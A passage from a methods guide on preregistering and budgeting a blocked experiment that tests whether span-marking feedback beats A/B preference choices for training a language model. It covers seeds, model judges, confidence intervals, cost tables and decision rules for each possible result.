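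The plan's most important entries are the main measure and the smallest gain worth having. Here the main measure is the share of blind human comparisons on new questions in which the full span method beats A/B choices. The smallest gain worth having is 5 points, or a 55% win rate, though a developer who would find marking expensive to introduce might set it higher. The plan also lists the side effects to test for, such as factual errors, and the largest acceptable loss on each.

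*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits the form into two parts, which suits this experiment well. Researchers file the first part, which defines the problem, data, measures and baselines, before training anything. They file the second part after tuning but before opening the test set. It records the final settings, any changes to the plan and whether anyone has already seen the test data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) adds the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding data, the instructions to any model judge, and a history of pilot tests, so that readers know if someone tried fifteen versions of the rewriting prompt.

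Vaccaro also allows plans with stages, provided the developer writes the decision rules beforehand. This experiment starts with a pilot block of 300 pairs that never counts toward the results. The developer uses it to tune the arms, time the annotators and measure how much identical runs differ. That measurement should happen this early because Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who ran their seed check late, advise others to do it before comparing recipes. A sensible decision rule would be to add a fixed number of blocks if the pilot runs vary by more than 5 points.

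### Objections to preregistration

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) raise several objections to preregistration in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. Researchers may favour safe hypotheses, or file plans early to claim an idea. They may also try harder to find a result they have publicly predicted. Showing that a method never works takes far more experiments than showing that it works once, so preregistration may do little for negative results. Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for studies that test a stated hypothesis in areas where a false result could do serious harm, such as medical or legal applications.

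Vaccaro rejects another objection, that preregistration makes no sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, arguing that cheap experiments need it more because researchers can try many versions and report one. In a simulation with 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether irrelevant numbers sway language models, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

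A plan doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Hofman and colleagues had six PhD students use their form on a practice problem, then asked what they would do if the test accuracy were disappointing. Three said they would take steps that meant going back to the test data. A dishonest researcher can also run the experiment first and file the plan afterwards.

For feedback methods, the arguments for a plan seem stronger than those against it. Collecting the labels is expensive, so few people will repeat the study to catch a mistake. The developer can explore freely in the pilot block, because the plan restricts only the test that follows. Predictions made this way sometimes turn out publicly to be wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that carefully selected training examples would beat random ones by more than 2 points, but the difference was 0.5. Someone who finds a full plan too burdensome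 can preregister just the human evaluation, as van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest.

### Collecting the labels in blocks

After the pilot, the developer repeats the whole collection several times. Each block has 300 new questions, 130 extra ones for the larger A/B arm, and 20 new annotators. After the annotators agree to take part, a computer assigns ten to A/B choices and ten to marking. Nobody does both, to avoid carry-over from the checklist. Each person works for about four or five hours. The same rule for excluding careless work applies to both groups, and the developer reports how many people each group lost.

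Collecting one large dataset and training on it with different seeds would be much cheaper, but it would miss the variation between datasets. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured how much this matters for a model that operates websites. They trained it on three fresh batches of data with eight seeds each. On the hardest of three tasks, the batch accounted for 48% of the variance in success and the seed for no more than 10%. Most of the rest came from differences between runs that neither explained. When they drew subsets from one batch instead of collecting new batches, the standard deviation fell from 36 points to 18 and the worst failures disappeared. Their batches contained the model's own attempts with corrections from another model, so the figures for human annotators could be quite different, but subsets of any dataset can understate how much results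 vary between datasets.

Recruiting this many people is realistic. The study of adversarial questions by Kaushik and colleagues involved 984 workers, counting those who checked the questions.

### Training and testing

In the pilot block, the developer searches the same 12 settings for every arm, combining two losses (DPO and APO-down), three learning rates, and either no supervised step or one in which the model first imitates that arm's preferred responses. Using the same search for every arm removes an advantage that only the arms with rewrites had in the original study. A model judge picks each arm's best setting on separate validation questions, and the developer uses that setting in every block. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that a plan can specify the tuning procedure when nobody can know the right settings in advance. The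 developer trains every arm three times in each block.

Each block also has new test questions (100 in the affordable version costed below, 200 in the stronger one) and its own human judges, none of whom labelled training data. For each of the five comparisons, a judge sees the document, the question and one answer from each arm, in random order and with the arms hidden. The answers rotate among each arm's three runs. The developer can use a model judge on many more questions and correct its results with the human verdicts, as long as each comparison has its own human sample. Fiedler recommends reporting how well the model judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, separately for each model and with intervals, before trusting a corrected score.

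The model judge should come from a family other than Llama, which wrote all the answers. A stricter option is to commit to a rule for choosing the judge instead of naming a model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose filing the plan and then using the first eligible model released afterwards, since nobody can have tuned the instructions to suit it. In their tests on two tasks with no real effect, instructions that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next about 73% of the time. Their tasks didn't involve choosing between chatbot answers, and a team using this method has to wait for a new model. The precaution matters most when a model judge alone decides the result.

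### Analysing the blocks

Each block uses new training questions, annotators, seeds, test questions and judges. These are all the things that could vary by chance, so the developer can treat each block's win rate as one observation. Suppose the full span method beats A/B choices in 66%, 71%, 58%, 69%, 74% and 64% of comparisons in six blocks. The average is 67% and the standard deviation is 5.7 points. With six observations, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the average, from 61% to 73%.

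The developer can also bootstrap whole blocks, keeping each block's runs, annotators and prompts together. With only six blocks, the resulting interval of about 63% to 71% is too narrow, so the calculation from the six averages is safer for the main result.

The other four comparisons need wider, 98.75% intervals to keep the chance of at least one false finding among them at or below 5%.

### Two budgets

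Choosing the number of seeds requires a guess at how much results vary between them. With GPT-5-mini as judge on the harmlessness task, the win rates in the study by Oh and colleagues had standard deviations of 1.0 to 5.2 points across three seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that demonstrating a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm and a 2-point gain about 100, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points at the usual 80% power. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* reports a standard deviation of less than 1 point.

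The example assumes that identical runs vary by 3 points, and that the difference between two arms varies by another 3 points with new questions and annotators. It also assumes that each training run costs $20. A human verdict costs $2.91, the same as an A/B choice, because it is the same task. These costs exclude the researchers' time.

| | Affordable version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 6 | 12 |
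| Pairs marked | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| A/B choices | 2,580 | 5,160 |
| Training runs | 108 | 216 |
| Test questions per block | 100 | 200 |
| Human comparisons | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost of labels | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of training | $2,160 | $4,320 |
| Cost of human comparisons | $8,730 | $34,920 |
| Pilot block and tuning | $3,940 | $3,940 |
| Total | $29,830 | $73,180 |
| Smallest detectable gain, main comparison | 9 points | 5 points |
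| Smallest detectable gain, other comparisons | 13 points | 6 points |

The smallest detectable gains are calculated for 80% power. Both versions could easily confirm a gain as large as the original 169 Elo points, which correspond to a 73% win rate. The affordable version is much less able to show what caused the gain, because better labels alone may add only a few percentage points to the win rate.

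Showing that the labels add nothing worthwhile is even harder. If their true effect were zero, the affordable version of the experiment would rule out a 5-point gain about one time in seven, and the stronger version about six times in ten.

### What to spend extra money on

Starting from the affordable version, the developer could change one thing at a time:

| Change | Extra cost | Smallest detectable gain, main comparison |
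|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.1 points |
| One run per arm in each block, instead of three | −$1,440 | 10.4 |
| A model judge on 1,000 more questions per block | $450 | 8.1 |
| Fifteen runs per arm in each block | $8,640 | 8.5 |
| Twice as many human comparisons | $8,730 | 7.6 |
| Two more blocks | $8,630 | 7.3 |

Going from one run to three is very good value, but further runs soon stop helping because they all learn from the same labels. The model judge looks like a bargain, though the figure is based on the judge agreeing with people 80% of the time and costing 1.5 cents per comparison. A judge that agreed with people less often would add little.

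After that, new blocks are the best addition. In the table they are only slightly better than extra verdicts, but they also give a better estimate of how much results vary and a better chance of seeing an occasional failure. On the hardest task in Sahu and Pandey's study, runs fell into two groups, with success near 9% or near 80%, and a statistical test on five runs gave little sign of this split.

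The pilot should replace these assumed noise levels with measured ones. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a preregistered study of agents in simulated mazes, shows how to do this. It uses 30 matched seeds to separate the variation due to seeds, mazes and repeated tests, then calculates how precise the results would be with other numbers of each.

### What each result would permit

The plan should also specify what the developer will conclude from each result. In the table, a "gain" means that the whole interval is above 50%, and "no worthwhile gain" means that the whole interval is below 55%. If the interval includes both 50% and 55%, the comparison is inconclusive. An interval entirely between 50% and 55% shows a real gain that is too small to matter, and the developer should report it that way.

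| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The full method, the span labels and the marks in rewriting all show gains | The method helps, and the annotators' marks improve both the labels and the rewriting. |
| The whole method helps, the labels alone do not, and the full method beats unguided rewriting | The marks help by guiding the rewriting. They do not rank the original responses usefully better than A/B choices do. |
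| The whole method helps, but shows no worthwhile gain over unguided rewriting | Most of the benefit is available without annotators. The developer should let the model revise its own answers. |
| The span labels show a gain, but the full method does not | Marking produces better labels. The developer should use them and drop the rewriting. |
| The whole method helps, and the comparisons that could explain it are inconclusive | The method helps for this model and kind of question, for unknown reasons. |
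| The whole method beats A/B choices but shows no worthwhile gain over the larger A/B arm | Marking gets more from each question, but not usefully more from each dollar. |
| A/B choices show no gain over shuffled labels | The experiment can't be relied on to compare the two kinds of label. A tie between them means nothing. |
| The whole method wins more comparisons but loses too much on another measure | The model wins more comparisons. The developer should not call it better without defending the trade. |
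| The main comparison is inconclusive | The experiment has not shown whether the method helps. The developer should report the interval, and should not say that the methods perform equally well. |

None of these conclusions extends to larger models or other kinds of question without a further test.

### A shorter standard for two or three runs

Many teams can't run six blocks. *DISCOVER* (2026), which proposes a way to choose training data for models that handle images and text, shows what a small study can still report. It fixes the seeds in advance and gives the result of every run it started. With 10% of the available data, the method beat random selection in all three matched runs, by 3.25 points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.12 to 4.37. The paper reports the uncertainty from test questions separately. With 5% of the data, random selection beat the method in the main run, but the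 extra runs showed that this reversal was within the noise.

A team with two or three runs per arm should do at least the following:

1. Write down the main measure, the number of runs and the seeds before training, and report every run, including any that fail.
2. Give both arms the same tuning budget and say how many settings each one tried.
3. Collect separate labels for each run if possible. If all the runs share one dataset, say so, because the results then say nothing about how a new group of annotators would change them.
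4. Add the control that tests the likeliest alternative explanation. For a method that rewrites responses, this is unguided rewriting. For a method that changes only the labels, it is shuffled labels.
5. Get at least 200 blind human comparisons between the two arms, spread over all the runs.
6. Give each run's win rate as well as the average.

Three matched runs can support a claim about a method only if they agree closely, because the 95% interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. With two runs it extends 9, so only a huge and consistent gain would count. With one run per arm, the worse method would come out ahead about 17% of the time when the true gain was 5 points, assuming the noise in the example and judges who made no mistakes. A team with one or two runs should therefore claim only that one trained model beat another.
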